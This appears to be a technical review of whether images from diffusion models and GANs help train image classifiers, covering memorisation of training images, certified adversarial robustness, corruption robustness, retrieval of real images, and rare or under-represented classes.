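Generators sometimes reproduce their training images. Carlini and colleagues measured how often in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). According to *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025), they drew $2^{20}$ images, about a million, from 16 diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. They then computed the ℓ2 distance from each generated image $\hat x$ to every training image $x$, and scored each pair by

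$$\frac{\|\hat x-x\|_2}{a\cdot \operatorname{mean}_{y\in N(\hat x)}\|\hat x-y\|_2}$$

where $N(\hat x)$ is the set of training images nearest to $\hat x$ and $a$ is a constant. A low score means that $\hat x$ is much closer to $x$ than to its other neighbours. Distance alone would be misleading, because a plain picture, such as a small aeroplane in a blue sky, is close to many others without being a copy of any.

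This method identified 1,280 memorised images, or 2.6% of the training set, so at least one in about 820 generated images was a near-copy. If EDM copied at the same rate, a set of 50 million images would contain at least 60,000 near-copies, many of them repeats.

Different generators tend to memorise the same photographs. A StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 memorised 361 images, of which 244 were among the 1,280. Carlini and colleagues would have expected an overlap of about 10 by chance.

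Better image scores don't rule out memorisation. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) describes a generator that sometimes produced near-duplicates of a training photograph of a bird after about 10,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. The longer training also improved its FID to 0.94. The generated bird was a mirror image of the original, so a pixel comparison would miss the match unless it also checked mirrored versions.

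Generated copies of training images do little to inflate a classifier's test score, because the classifier already has the originals. They could matter if an original is nearly identical to a test image. Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as duplicates. The test images came from the same collection, so some probably have near-duplicates in the training set too. Those would also raise the scores of networks trained without generated images, although generated copies might add to the effect.

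The greater risk is to privacy. CIFAR-10 is public, so publishing copies of its images reveals nothing new, but a hospital that released images generated from its patients' scans could expose some of the originals. This risk grows with the number of images released. If a generator reproduces a particular scan once in every ten million samples, a set of one million images has about a 10% chance of containing a copy, and a set of 50 million has a chance of over 99%. Removing duplicates before training can help, but Carlini and colleagues expected it to work much better for generators trained on very large datasets than for those trained on CIFAR-10, where memorisation depended less on duplication.

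## Do generated samples improve provable robustness?

An attack test can only show that known attacks failed. A defence may still have weaknesses that nobody has looked for, like the one an adapted attack exposed in MeanSparse. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out a related problem with adversarial training. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

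A proof of robustness covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet. Exact proofs take too long for ordinary networks, so researchers build classifiers whose robustness is easier to prove. One method, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Another limits how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. Generated training images have raised certified accuracy with both methods.

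### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of an image, runs a network on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. If $p$ is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result of the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This radius is due to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019).

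The formula holds for any network because it is derived from the one that is easiest to attack. Among all networks with the same $p$, this is one that separates the winning class from the rest by a flat boundary. If the boundary is a distance $R$ from the image, the noise crosses it with probability $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$, which must equal $1-p$. Moving the image straight towards the boundary by $R$ makes the vote a tie.

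With $\sigma = 0.25$, a 90% majority gives a radius of 0.32 and a 99% majority gives 0.58. We can only estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the certificate uses a cautious lower bound on $p$ and has a chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 0.80.

Sehwag and colleagues used these values of $\sigma$ and the number of copies. They trained their networks on real and generated CIFAR-10 images with the loss

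$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+n)\big)$$

where $n$ is random Gaussian noise and $\beta = 6$. This is the TRADES loss with noise in place of the attack, so training doesn't need ten attack steps per image. The table gives their results at an ℓ2 budget of 110/255, or about 0.43, for which about 96% of the noisy copies must agree.

| Extra training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
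| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | baseline | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| 500,000 photographs | baseline | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| 10 million generated | ResNet-18 | 79.4% | 64.6% |
| 10 million generated | WRN-28-10 | 80.4% | 66.2% |

Sehwag and colleagues took the baselines from Carmon and colleagues and don't name the network that produced them. Network size is unlikely to explain the gain, though, since even the small ResNet-18 beat both baselines. The generated set was twenty times as large as the set of photographs, so the result doesn't mean that a generated image is as useful as a photograph.

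The ℓ2 budget is 111/255 because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 change of about that size. A certificate for this budget therefore also covers every ℓ∞ attack of 2/255. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, more than twice the largest that this set-up can give, so these certificates are for a much weaker attacker than the one in most CIFAR-10 results.

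A diffusion model can also help smoothing by removing noise from the input before classification. *DensePure* (2022) does this, but it uses the model itself at test time instead of using its samples in training.

### A limit on how fast the scores can change

Certifying one image by smoothing took Sehwag and colleagues over 10,000 passes through the network. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one, and its certificate has no chance of error. Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores that the network gives to the classes. The network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for any two inputs,

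$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

An attacker who changes the input by $r$ can therefore change the list of scores by at most $Lr$. The most damaging use of this is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount, $Lr/\sqrt2$ each, which closes the margin between them by $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The answer cannot change as long as

$$r < \frac{\text{top score} - \text{second score}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

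For example, if $L = 1$ and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the radius is 0.21. This covers an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14) but not 72/255 (about 0.28). For ℓ∞ attacks, with $L$ defined by the largest change in any score, the $\sqrt2$ becomes 2.

Finding a small $L$ is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid bound, but it is often too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together the two layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Many designs keep the bound close to the true constant by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

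These restrictions make it harder for a network to fit its training data. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that Lipschitz-bounded networks tend to underfit, and may do so even with many parameters.

### Gains in deterministic certificates

In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added EDM images to the training data of four existing architectures. For CIFAR-10, they used sets of 1, 5 and 10 million generated images that Wang and colleagues had also used, and they trained in the same way, with epochs of 50,000 images, 30% real and 70% generated.

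Hu, Leino and colleagues built CHORD LiResNet by adding eight wide orthogonal layers to an earlier design, and trained it on three EDM images for every real one. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaced convolutions with shifts of the image's features, which made it practical to train Lipschitz-bounded networks with over a billion parameters. For CIFAR-10, it used the same generated images as Hu, Leino and colleagues.

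The table compares the certified accuracy of each network on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images. For the first four networks, it gives the best result among the three set sizes and the result without generated images after the same number of epochs.

| Network | Budget | Without | With | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.00% | 37.53% | 3.53 |
| SortNet, no dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.50% | 41.78% | 5.28 |
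| GloroNet-L | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% | 2.91 |
| LOT-L | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.39% | 69.05% | 4.66 |
| CHORD LiResNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 69.2% | 78.1% | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | ℓ2, 36/255 | 73.2% | 79.2% | 6.0 |

The SortNet gain overstates the benefit of generated images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 39.72% without generated images. Accuracy with generated images was only about two points higher.

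Most of CHORD LiResNet's gain came from using any generated images. An equal mix of real images and images from an older diffusion model already gave 75.6%. Switching to EDM added 0.5 points, discarding the fifth of the images that a classifier rated worst added 0.4, and raising the generated share from half to three quarters added 1.6. The filtering classifier was trained on 940 million outside photographs, so these results do not come from CIFAR-10 alone. Filtering helped more on CIFAR-100, where it added 1.2 points, probably because the generator produces more mislabelled images when there are a hundred classes.

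On CIFAR-10, generated images helped LipNeXt even more at larger perturbation budgets. They raised certified accuracy by 9.2 points at 72/255, from 58.8% to 68.0%, and by 11.6 points at 108/255, from 43.3% to 54.9%. On CIFAR-100, the gains instead shrank as the budget grew, from 7.1 points at 36/255 to 6.6 at 72/255 and 5.3 at 108/255.

A 512-million-parameter LipNeXt, also trained with generated images, reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the highest figure in the paper's comparison. It beat the smaller version by 2.5 points at that budget, but by less than one point at either larger budget.

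There is less evidence from ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list results for BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network from 2025, whose certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 37.6% to 40.7% with generated images. Without generated images, their own LipNeXt reached 40.3% with one billion parameters and 41.2% with two billion. Generated images therefore brought BRONet slightly above a newer network with more than ten times as many parameters. The obvious next experiment is to train the larger networks on generated images too.

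### Do the images help for the same reasons?

In adversarial training, generated images help partly by making it harder for a network to memorise its training set. Altstidl and colleagues found signs of the same effect in certified training. Before adding generated data, they measured each network's generalisation gap (the difference between its clean accuracy on training and test images). Networks with larger gaps gained more certified accuracy from the generated images, which also closed most of the gap.

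Without generated images, removing dropout from SortNet widened its generalisation gap from 4.16 to 12.89 points and lowered its certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. With generated images, the network did better without dropout, reaching 41.71% certified accuracy after the same number of epochs. The images apparently prevented memorisation in place of dropout, without limiting what the network could learn.

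But the source of the gain differed between networks. LOT-L mainly classified more images correctly. Its clean accuracy rose by 4.8 points and its certified accuracy by 4.66, while its certified radii hardly changed. SortNet's clean accuracy stayed almost the same, and its gain came from larger radii on images it could already classify.

Certified training also seems to need fewer distinct images. GloroNet-L trained for 2,400 epochs on 84 million generated images, counting repeats. It reached 68.05% certified accuracy when those images came from a set of one million, each used about 84 times, and 68.11% when they came from a set of ten million. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change such results by half a point or more, so a gap of 0.06 points is negligible. Longer training mattered much more. With generated images, LOT-L gained about 1.5 points when they extended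 training from 200 to 600 epochs, but without generated images it gained nothing from the extra epochs.

One reason may be that these networks had little robust overfitting even without generated images. Their certified accuracy fell on average by less than half a point between the best epoch and the last, whereas Wang and colleagues saw a fall of 9.08 points in adversarial training. Larger networks may need more images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson found that enlarging LipNeXt without generated images eventually lowered its certified accuracy while clean accuracy kept rising, which they attribute to the small training set.

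Hu, Leino and colleagues instead argue that generated images help because they are easier to classify than photographs. Without them, they argue, a Lipschitz-bounded network uses much of its limited capacity to memorise hard examples near the boundary between classes. Their evidence is that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that diffusion images show each class in a simpler form.

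If they are right, the network has too little capacity for its data, whereas a large generalisation gap suggests that it has too little data for its capacity. Each may be true of different networks. Hu, Leino and colleagues added eight wide layers to a network that already trained on generated images, and its certified accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.4%, so capacity was clearly a constraint there. The largest LipNeXt models seem to have had too little data instead. One could test the idea by training the same network once with generated images and once with an equal number of new photographs. If generated images help because they are easy, the network trained with them should do better.

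The theory of how robustness carries over from generated to real data also applies to provable robustness. Moving an input changes the radius from the margin formula by at most the distance moved. So if misclassified images count as having a radius of zero and the class proportions match, the average certified radius on real and generated data differs by at most the conditional Wasserstein distance. As with average robustness, we can infer little from this bound about accuracy at a fixed budget.

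### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Hu, Leino and colleagues measured both the lower and the upper bound on CHORD LiResNet's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36/255 | 78.1% | 82.3% | 4.2 |
| 72/255 | 66.6% | 76.4% | 9.8 |
| 108/255 | 53.5% | 69.6% | 16.1 |

At the smallest budget, few images have neither a certificate nor a known attack that succeeds, but at the largest, about one in six do.

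Loose proofs only partly explain why certified accuracy is low. Huang and colleagues note that networks built for certification also do worse under attack than adversarially trained networks, especially those trained on generated images. CHORD LiResNet scored 69.6% at a budget of about 0.42, while Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 scored 84.86% at the larger budget of 0.5.

The gap between certified and empirical robust accuracy is even larger for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. Trained with EDM images, SortNet reaches 41.78% certified accuracy, while WRN-70-16 reaches 70.69% under AutoAttack. The best figures were about 17 points apart before generated data was used and are now 29 points apart. Generated images have therefore helped adversarial training more than certified training at this radius, although much longer training and larger sets of images also contributed to the 70.69%.

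Smoothing certifies more images than Lipschitz bounds do at similar ℓ2 budgets. Sehwag and colleagues' 66.2% at 110/255 is still about ten points above the 55.8% that the largest LipNeXt for CIFAR-10 reached at 108/255. Smoothing's main drawback is the computation it needs at test time. According to Hu, Leino and colleagues, researchers usually test smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images because certifying them all would take too long.

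## Do generated samples help when there is no attacker?

Most classifiers never face an attacker, so it matters whether generated images also improve ordinary training. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) trained a small WideResNet normally, with and without the EDM images that Wang and colleagues released. Adding a million generated images raised test accuracy from 94.61% to 95.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.43% to 80.26% on CIFAR-100.

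Generated images raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.2 points, while Wang and colleagues gained nine points of robust accuracy from a million EDM images. The images removed about a fifth of the errors in both cases, but the ordinary classifier had fewer errors to remove. Ordinary training has easier ways to remove errors than robust training does, and images from some generators make the classifier less accurate.

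### Training on generated images alone

If a generator had learned the real distribution perfectly, a classifier trained only on its samples would do as well as one trained on real images. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) used this to test generators in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images, and measured its accuracy on real validation images.

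| Training images | Size | FID | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 128 × 128 | 1.61 | 68.82% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 4.22 | 40.64% |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 46.05 | 54.05% |
| Real | 256 × 256 | 2.47 | 73.09% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 38.05 | 54.83% |

BigGAN-deep was the best GAN of its time, and its images looked almost like photographs, but classifiers trained on them were about 30 points less accurate than classifiers trained on real images. HAM, which builds an image piece by piece, and VQ-VAE-2, a variational autoencoder, had far worse FIDs, but classifiers trained on their images were 12 to 13 points more accurate than those trained on BigGAN-deep's. Accuracy on individual classes also showed that BigGAN-deep had failed to learn some of them, which nobody had noticed from its FID.

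Ravuri and Vinyals then trained the classifier on real and generated images together, instead of on generated images alone. Adding low-variety samples from BigGAN-deep raised top-5 accuracy by 0.2%. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the classifier's five best guesses. Every other generated set made the classifier worse.

A good score on this test does not prove that a generator has learned the distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$ is

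$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}\,p(y)$$

so a classifier needs only the ratio of $p(x\mid y)$ to $p(x)$. Suppose a generator produces perfect images half the time and pure noise the other half. Both terms of the ratio are then half as large for every real image, and a flexible enough classifier can still learn the right labels. Like FID, the test also doesn't penalise a generator for copying its training set.

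Accuracy also doesn't take into account the probabilities that a classifier gives, so higher accuracy from generated images doesn't imply better calibration. When a well-calibrated classifier reports 80% confidence, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 scores as well on accuracy as one that gives it 0.99. The Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, would separate them, but Ravuri and Vinyals found little practical benefit in using it to compare generators.

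### A fine-tuned diffusion model

Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, got much closer to the accuracy that real training data gives. They fine-tuned Imagen, a large text-to-image diffusion model, on ImageNet's training images, with the class names as prompts. A ResNet-50 trained only on images generated by the fine-tuned model reached 64.96% accuracy at 256 × 256 pixels, about eight points below what Ravuri and Vinyals got with real images of that size. Generating the images at 1024 × 1024 raised accuracy to 69.24%.

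Fine-tuning was essential, as Azizi and colleagues report that images from the original Imagen, prompted with short class descriptions, produce a very poor ImageNet classifier. One reason is that a class name can refer to several things, or to something that looks systematically different in ImageNet. Another is that Imagen normally uses strong guidance, which makes each sample match its prompt more closely but reduces variety. Weak guidance produced the best classifiers.

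Adding the generated images to the real ones also improved accuracy for both ResNets and vision transformers. This gain was harder to achieve than one on a new dataset, because researchers had spent years tuning training recipes for ImageNet.

However, Imagen was trained on a large collection of captioned images before it was trained on ImageNet. Azizi and colleagues compare their method to knowledge transfer, in which a classifier learns from a larger model. We therefore can't infer from their result how much a generator trained only on ImageNet could help.

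### Newer generators, worse training sets

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers trained on images from newer text-to-image models were generally less accurate, even though the newer models followed prompts better. They tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 200 ImageNet classes. For each model, they generated 500 images per class with the class name as the prompt, trained a ResNet-50 on these images alone, and tested it on real ones.

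The decline was also clear in object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. Training on real images gave an average precision of 20.2. Training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) gave 11.9, Flux-dev (2024) gave 6.5, and Qwen-Image (2025) gave 3.1.

Part of the problem is that the generated images lack variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured density, which counts how many generated images fall close to real ones in a feature space, and coverage, the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. Many of the poor training sets had high density and low coverage, so their images clustered around a few typical views of each class. Classifiers trained on these images did badly on real photographs, even though classifiers trained on photographs recognised the generated images fairly easily.

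Longer prompts raised both coverage and the classifiers' accuracy. To write them, the researchers had a language model describe each real training image in two or three sentences. But this method requires real images, which could be used to train the classifiers directly.

The second problem is fine detail. Adamkiewicz and colleagues separated shape from texture by training one classifier on depth maps, which keep only the shapes in an image, and another limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The gap between real and generated data was much smaller for shapes than for textures, and detailed prompts hardly improved the textures.

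Some of this damage comes from the compression that most current diffusion models use. Passing real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and training on the output reduced accuracy on real images only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but for a classifier restricted to fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. The autoencoder of Flux, a much newer model, did about as well, so compression can't explain why newer models make worse training sets.

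These results don't contradict the 2023 gains on ImageNet, because Adamkiewicz and colleagues did not fine-tune the generators on the target dataset and trained only on generated images. Their results are a reason not to choose a generator by its release date or by how good its images look, particularly if the training set will contain no real images.

In other fields too, generated images work better as an addition to real ones than as a replacement. In *MorphGen* (2025), which generates microscope images of cells, a classifier trained to distinguish ten cell treatments reached 67.7% with real images, 54% with generated ones and 71.2% with both. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) reports that adding generated embryo images could help, but replacing real images with them lowered accuracy.

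### Retrieving real images instead

If a generator was trained on billions of images, a classifier could be trained directly on some of them. The generator cannot contain more information about the world than its training data does, by the data processing inequality. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares generated images with real ones retrieved from the generator's training set.

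They chose Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its training data, a collection of two billion captioned images called LAION-2B, was public. For each of five classification tasks, they built one training set of generated images and another of images retrieved from LAION-2B. A language model wrote captions for each class, and Stable Diffusion generated images from them. The retrieved images were those whose captions contained the class name, or whose content or caption was close to the class name according to CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They kept the 30% of images in each set that best matched their labels, and removed retrieved images that duplicated test images.

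Then they fine-tuned a CLIP model on each set and evaluated it in two ways. Linear probing measures how useful the model's features are by training a simple classifier on them with the task's real training images. Zero-shot accuracy measures how well the model matches test images to class names with no further training.

The generated images helped most on a dataset of aircraft types, where 139,000 of them raised linear probing accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%. The same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Geng and colleagues needed 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones, and even then zero-shot accuracy was 28.9% with the generated images, compared with 39.5% with the retrieved ones.

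On the other four tasks, retrieved images were also at least as good as generated ones when the sets were the same size. Generated images lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, car models and flowers. On textures, they raised it from 56.3% to 59.6%, but accuracy fell again beyond 110,000 images. Mixing the two kinds didn't help either. Adding generated aircraft images to the full retrieved set made the model significantly worse than training on the retrieved set alone.

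Geng and colleagues traced the gap to two kinds of error. Generated aircraft often had the wrong number of engines or wheels, which matters when telling one Airbus model from another. The images also had small artifacts, such as blurred edges. To separate the two, they added noise to retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This introduced the generator's artifacts but, at moderate noise levels, left the engines and wheels intact.

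Any amount of this treatment reduced accuracy on aircraft, so the artifacts are harmful. The treated photographs were still better training data than fully generated images, so wrong content must also account for part of the gap. On ImageNet, where most classes differ in more obvious ways, only strong noise had much effect.

The result is more surprising because the CLIP model had already been trained on the retrieved images, as part of LAION-2B. They must have helped by concentrating its training on the relevant classes. Generated images do this too, but they also introduce errors.

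Earlier work had found much the same. According to Geng and colleagues, Burg and colleagues (2023) found that retrieved images beat generated ones when few real training images were available, even if the generator had been fine-tuned on the task. The two did equally well when the starting point was all of ImageNet. Medicine was an exception, where images from a generator adapted to real medical images beat medical images retrieved from LAION. This makes sense, since the adaptation gave the generator information that LAION may well have lacked.

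Later papers have improved the generated sets. *LoFT* (2025) uses a few real images per class to guide the generator. Fine-tuning CLIP on the generated images gave higher ImageNet accuracy than fine-tuning it on those few real images, which gave 70.48% with 16 per class. But the generator had learned from far more than 16 images per class, so this comparison doesn't answer the objection. Answering it would require generated images to give higher accuracy than the few real ones combined with any useful images found by searching the generator's training data.

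Retrieval isn't always possible or useful. The generator's owner may keep its training data secret, or the data may be private medical records. If the generator learned only from the classifier's own training set, as in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments, a search would only return images the classifier has already trained on.

### Blur, noise and other corruptions

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain the usual test images with common corruptions such as blur and fog, and the score is the average accuracy across all the corruptions. Siedel and colleagues tested whether training on generated images raises this score, alone and together with two other methods.

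TrivialAugment distorts each training image with a randomly chosen operation, such as a rotation or a change of colour. Style transfer redraws the image with the textures of a painting. It does this by passing both through a network and adjusting the features $c$ of the training image to match the statistics of the painting's features $s$:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\mathrm{sd}(s)\,\frac{c-\mathrm{mean}(c)}{\mathrm{sd}(c)}+\mathrm{mean}(s)$$

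A second network then turns the adjusted features back into an image. The shapes stay mostly the same, but the textures no longer indicate the class.

The table gives results on CIFAR-100 with and without generated images.

| Other augmentation | Clean, without | Clean, with | Corrupted, without | Corrupted, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 77.43% | 80.26% | 48.84% | 51.96% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.85% | 82.27% | 65.87% | 67.10% |
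| style transfer | 78.94% | 81.25% | 62.27% | 63.69% |
| both | 82.09% | 82.40% | 70.10% | 71.56% |

Generated images raised every score, but TrivialAugment and style transfer improved robustness to corruption far more. TrivialAugment alone added 17 points, compared with three for generated images alone. With TrivialAugment already in use, generated images raised clean accuracy by only 0.42 points, compared with 2.83 without it. Each figure is the best of three runs, so a difference of 0.4 points could easily be chance.

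Siedel and colleagues suggest that style transfer suits generated images because it replaces their unrealistic textures and keeps their good shapes. This fits Adamkiewicz and colleagues' findings about textures. When Siedel and colleagues tuned the method on CIFAR, it worked best to stylise a larger share of the generated images than of the real ones. Stylising all the generated CIFAR-10 images raised their FID from 2.52 to 52.03, yet moderate stylisation improved the classifiers, so FID is a poor guide here too.

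Not every rule-based method combined well with the rest. Erasing random patches and adding noise raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by another 2.23 points. Adding Mixup and the related method CutMix lowered accuracy by 2.49 points, although these two work well with other rule-based methods.

With the best combination and 600 epochs of training, accuracy reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. The previous best method, NoisyMix, reached 92.8% and 72.78% when Siedel and colleagues trained it for as long. On a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, their lead was larger, at 50.15% to 41.31%. But here too the generator had learned from ImageNet, so this lead doesn't show what a generator can add to a fixed training set.

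They also point out a problem with tuning such methods. Researchers usually set aside part of the training set to choose the share of generated images. If the generator was trained on that part too, its images will resemble the held-out ones, and the chosen share will be too high.

### Photographs from elsewhere

A classifier may also be used on photographs taken by different people, in different places or in a different style from its training images. In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) added images from a diffusion model to real training data. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this consistently improved accuracy on test sets from other distributions.

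Such gains may not extend to ordinary test images. Azizi and colleagues cite two papers in which images from Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning did not improve accuracy on ImageNet's standard validation set. In dermatology, Bissoto and colleagues (2021) tried four kinds of GAN and found that generated images helped on test sets from other sources but not on the standard test set. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) describe this result in a review of the field in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*.

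A plausible reason is that generated images differ somewhat from the training set. This is a disadvantage on ordinary test images, which the real training images already match best. But the training set is a poor match for images from other sources, and there the extra variety can help by making the classifier depend less on the training set's peculiarities. Siedel and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained on stylised images, where the share that gave the best accuracy was generally higher for corrupted images than for clean ones.

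### Rare classes

Generated images seem most attractive where real ones are hardest to get. Kumarasinghe and colleagues studied photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. Their training set of 8,012 images had 5,364 of ordinary moles but only 92 of the rarest class, a benign growth called dermatofibroma. They trained a diffusion model on these images alone and used it to generate 275,472 new ones.

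Accuracy would be misleading here, because a classifier could ignore the rare classes and still do well. The researchers instead used

$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

where the recall $R$ is the share of a class's lesions that the classifier finds, and the precision $P$ is the share of its answers for that class that are right. $F_2$ gives more weight to recall. A classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.71, while one with the two reversed scores 0.54. Averaging over the seven classes, whatever their size, gives the macro-$F_2$.

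| Added to 8,012 real images | Macro-$F_2$ |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.515 |
| 8,012 generated, chosen at random | 0.556 |
| 8,012 generated, from the settings with the best FID | 0.570 |
| 8,012 generated, chosen by a different mix of measures for each class | 0.584 to 0.587 |
| 20,000 generated, chosen at random | 0.555 |
| 20,000 generated, chosen class by class | 0.586 |

The researchers trained only the last layer of a pretrained transformer on the lesion images. Each result with generated images is an average of 30 runs, and every run beat the classifier trained on real images alone. But they trained the real-image classifier only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that choosing generated images class by class works better than choosing them by FID, though this advantage disappeared with a ResNet-50.

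Increasing the number of generated images from 8,012 to 20,000 made no difference. The generated sets kept the class proportions of the real set, so the smaller sets contained only about 92 new images of dermatofibroma. The experiment therefore doesn't test the most obvious use of a generator, which is to make the rare classes as common as the others.

Kumarasinghe and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated images alone. Images chosen at random gave an $F_2$ of 0.548 for vascular lesions, which had 114 real training images, but only 0.156 for dermatofibroma. Choosing images by FID raised the score for vascular lesions to 0.680 but, if anything, lowered the score for dermatofibroma. These figures are rough because the real validation set had fewer than 30 images of each class. Still, a setting that improves the generated images of one rare class may not improve those of another.

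The method of generating images matters more when there are even fewer real ones. *Beyond Objects* (2025) compares its own method with an older one on aircraft types. With one real image per class, its method gave 25.18% accuracy and the older one 18.3%. With 16 real images per class, the figures were 80.53% and 78.91%. The 15 extra real images per class raised accuracy by at least 55 percentage points with either method, whereas switching to the better method raised it by less than 7.

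### Groups that the generator has learned poorly

The groups with the fewest photographs are also the ones about which a generator has the least to learn from. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, worked out what this implies for the classifier. Suppose no kind of image is more than $C$ times as common in real data as in the training distribution. Then for any classifier $h$

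$$\text{error of } h \text{ on real data}\;\le\; C\times \text{error of } h \text{ on the training distribution}$$

because each kind of image that $h$ gets wrong is at most $C$ times as common in real use.

If a group makes up 5% of patients but only 0.1% of a generator's images, $C$ is at least 50. A classifier could misclassify the whole group and still have an error of only 0.1% on generated data. If the generator omits the group, no finite $C$ exists and no number of generated samples will help.

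Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on one distribution and wrong almost everywhere on another, even when the two are arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance. This is consistent with Sehwag and colleagues' theorem, which limits the loss of average robustness. A classifier whose prediction changes between a generated image and a real one right next to it has very little robustness to lose.

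To show that such classifiers exist in practice, they used four recent generators to make 32,200 counterparts of real ImageNet images. They then built a classifier that was wrong on at most 0.5% of the generated images but on 99.25% of the real ones. Networks trained in the normal way did not behave like this, and those with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on real ones too. The theorem therefore describes an unusual failure, but one that testing on generated data cannot rule out.

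Keeping some real data in the mixture limits the damage from a bad generator. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training distribution is real, every kind of real image is at least $\alpha$ times as common in training as in use, so $C$ is at most $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.3$, the error on real data is at most about 3.3 times the error on the mixture, however bad the generator is. Like the earlier bounds, this one assumes that the real part consists of fresh draws. If a group has only 92 real photographs, the mixture doesn't add any more, and the classifier may memorise them.

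A generator that has learned a group poorly can also produce inaccurate samples of it rather than leave it out. Kumarasinghe and colleagues describe 2025 work by another team, also led by a Wang, in which diffusion models often produced medically inaccurate pictures of skin diseases. Training on these pictures made diagnosis worse. After the researchers used experts' feedback to correct the generator, training on its images improved accuracy by 9 to 14 points.

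Experts can also screen the generated images, as in a study by Nagi and colleagues (2026), where paediatric dermatologists approved or rejected each one. Training with the approved images worked better than training with all the generated images or with real images alone. The largest gain was for patients with dark skin, who were under-represented in the real data, but the comparison included only seven of these patients.

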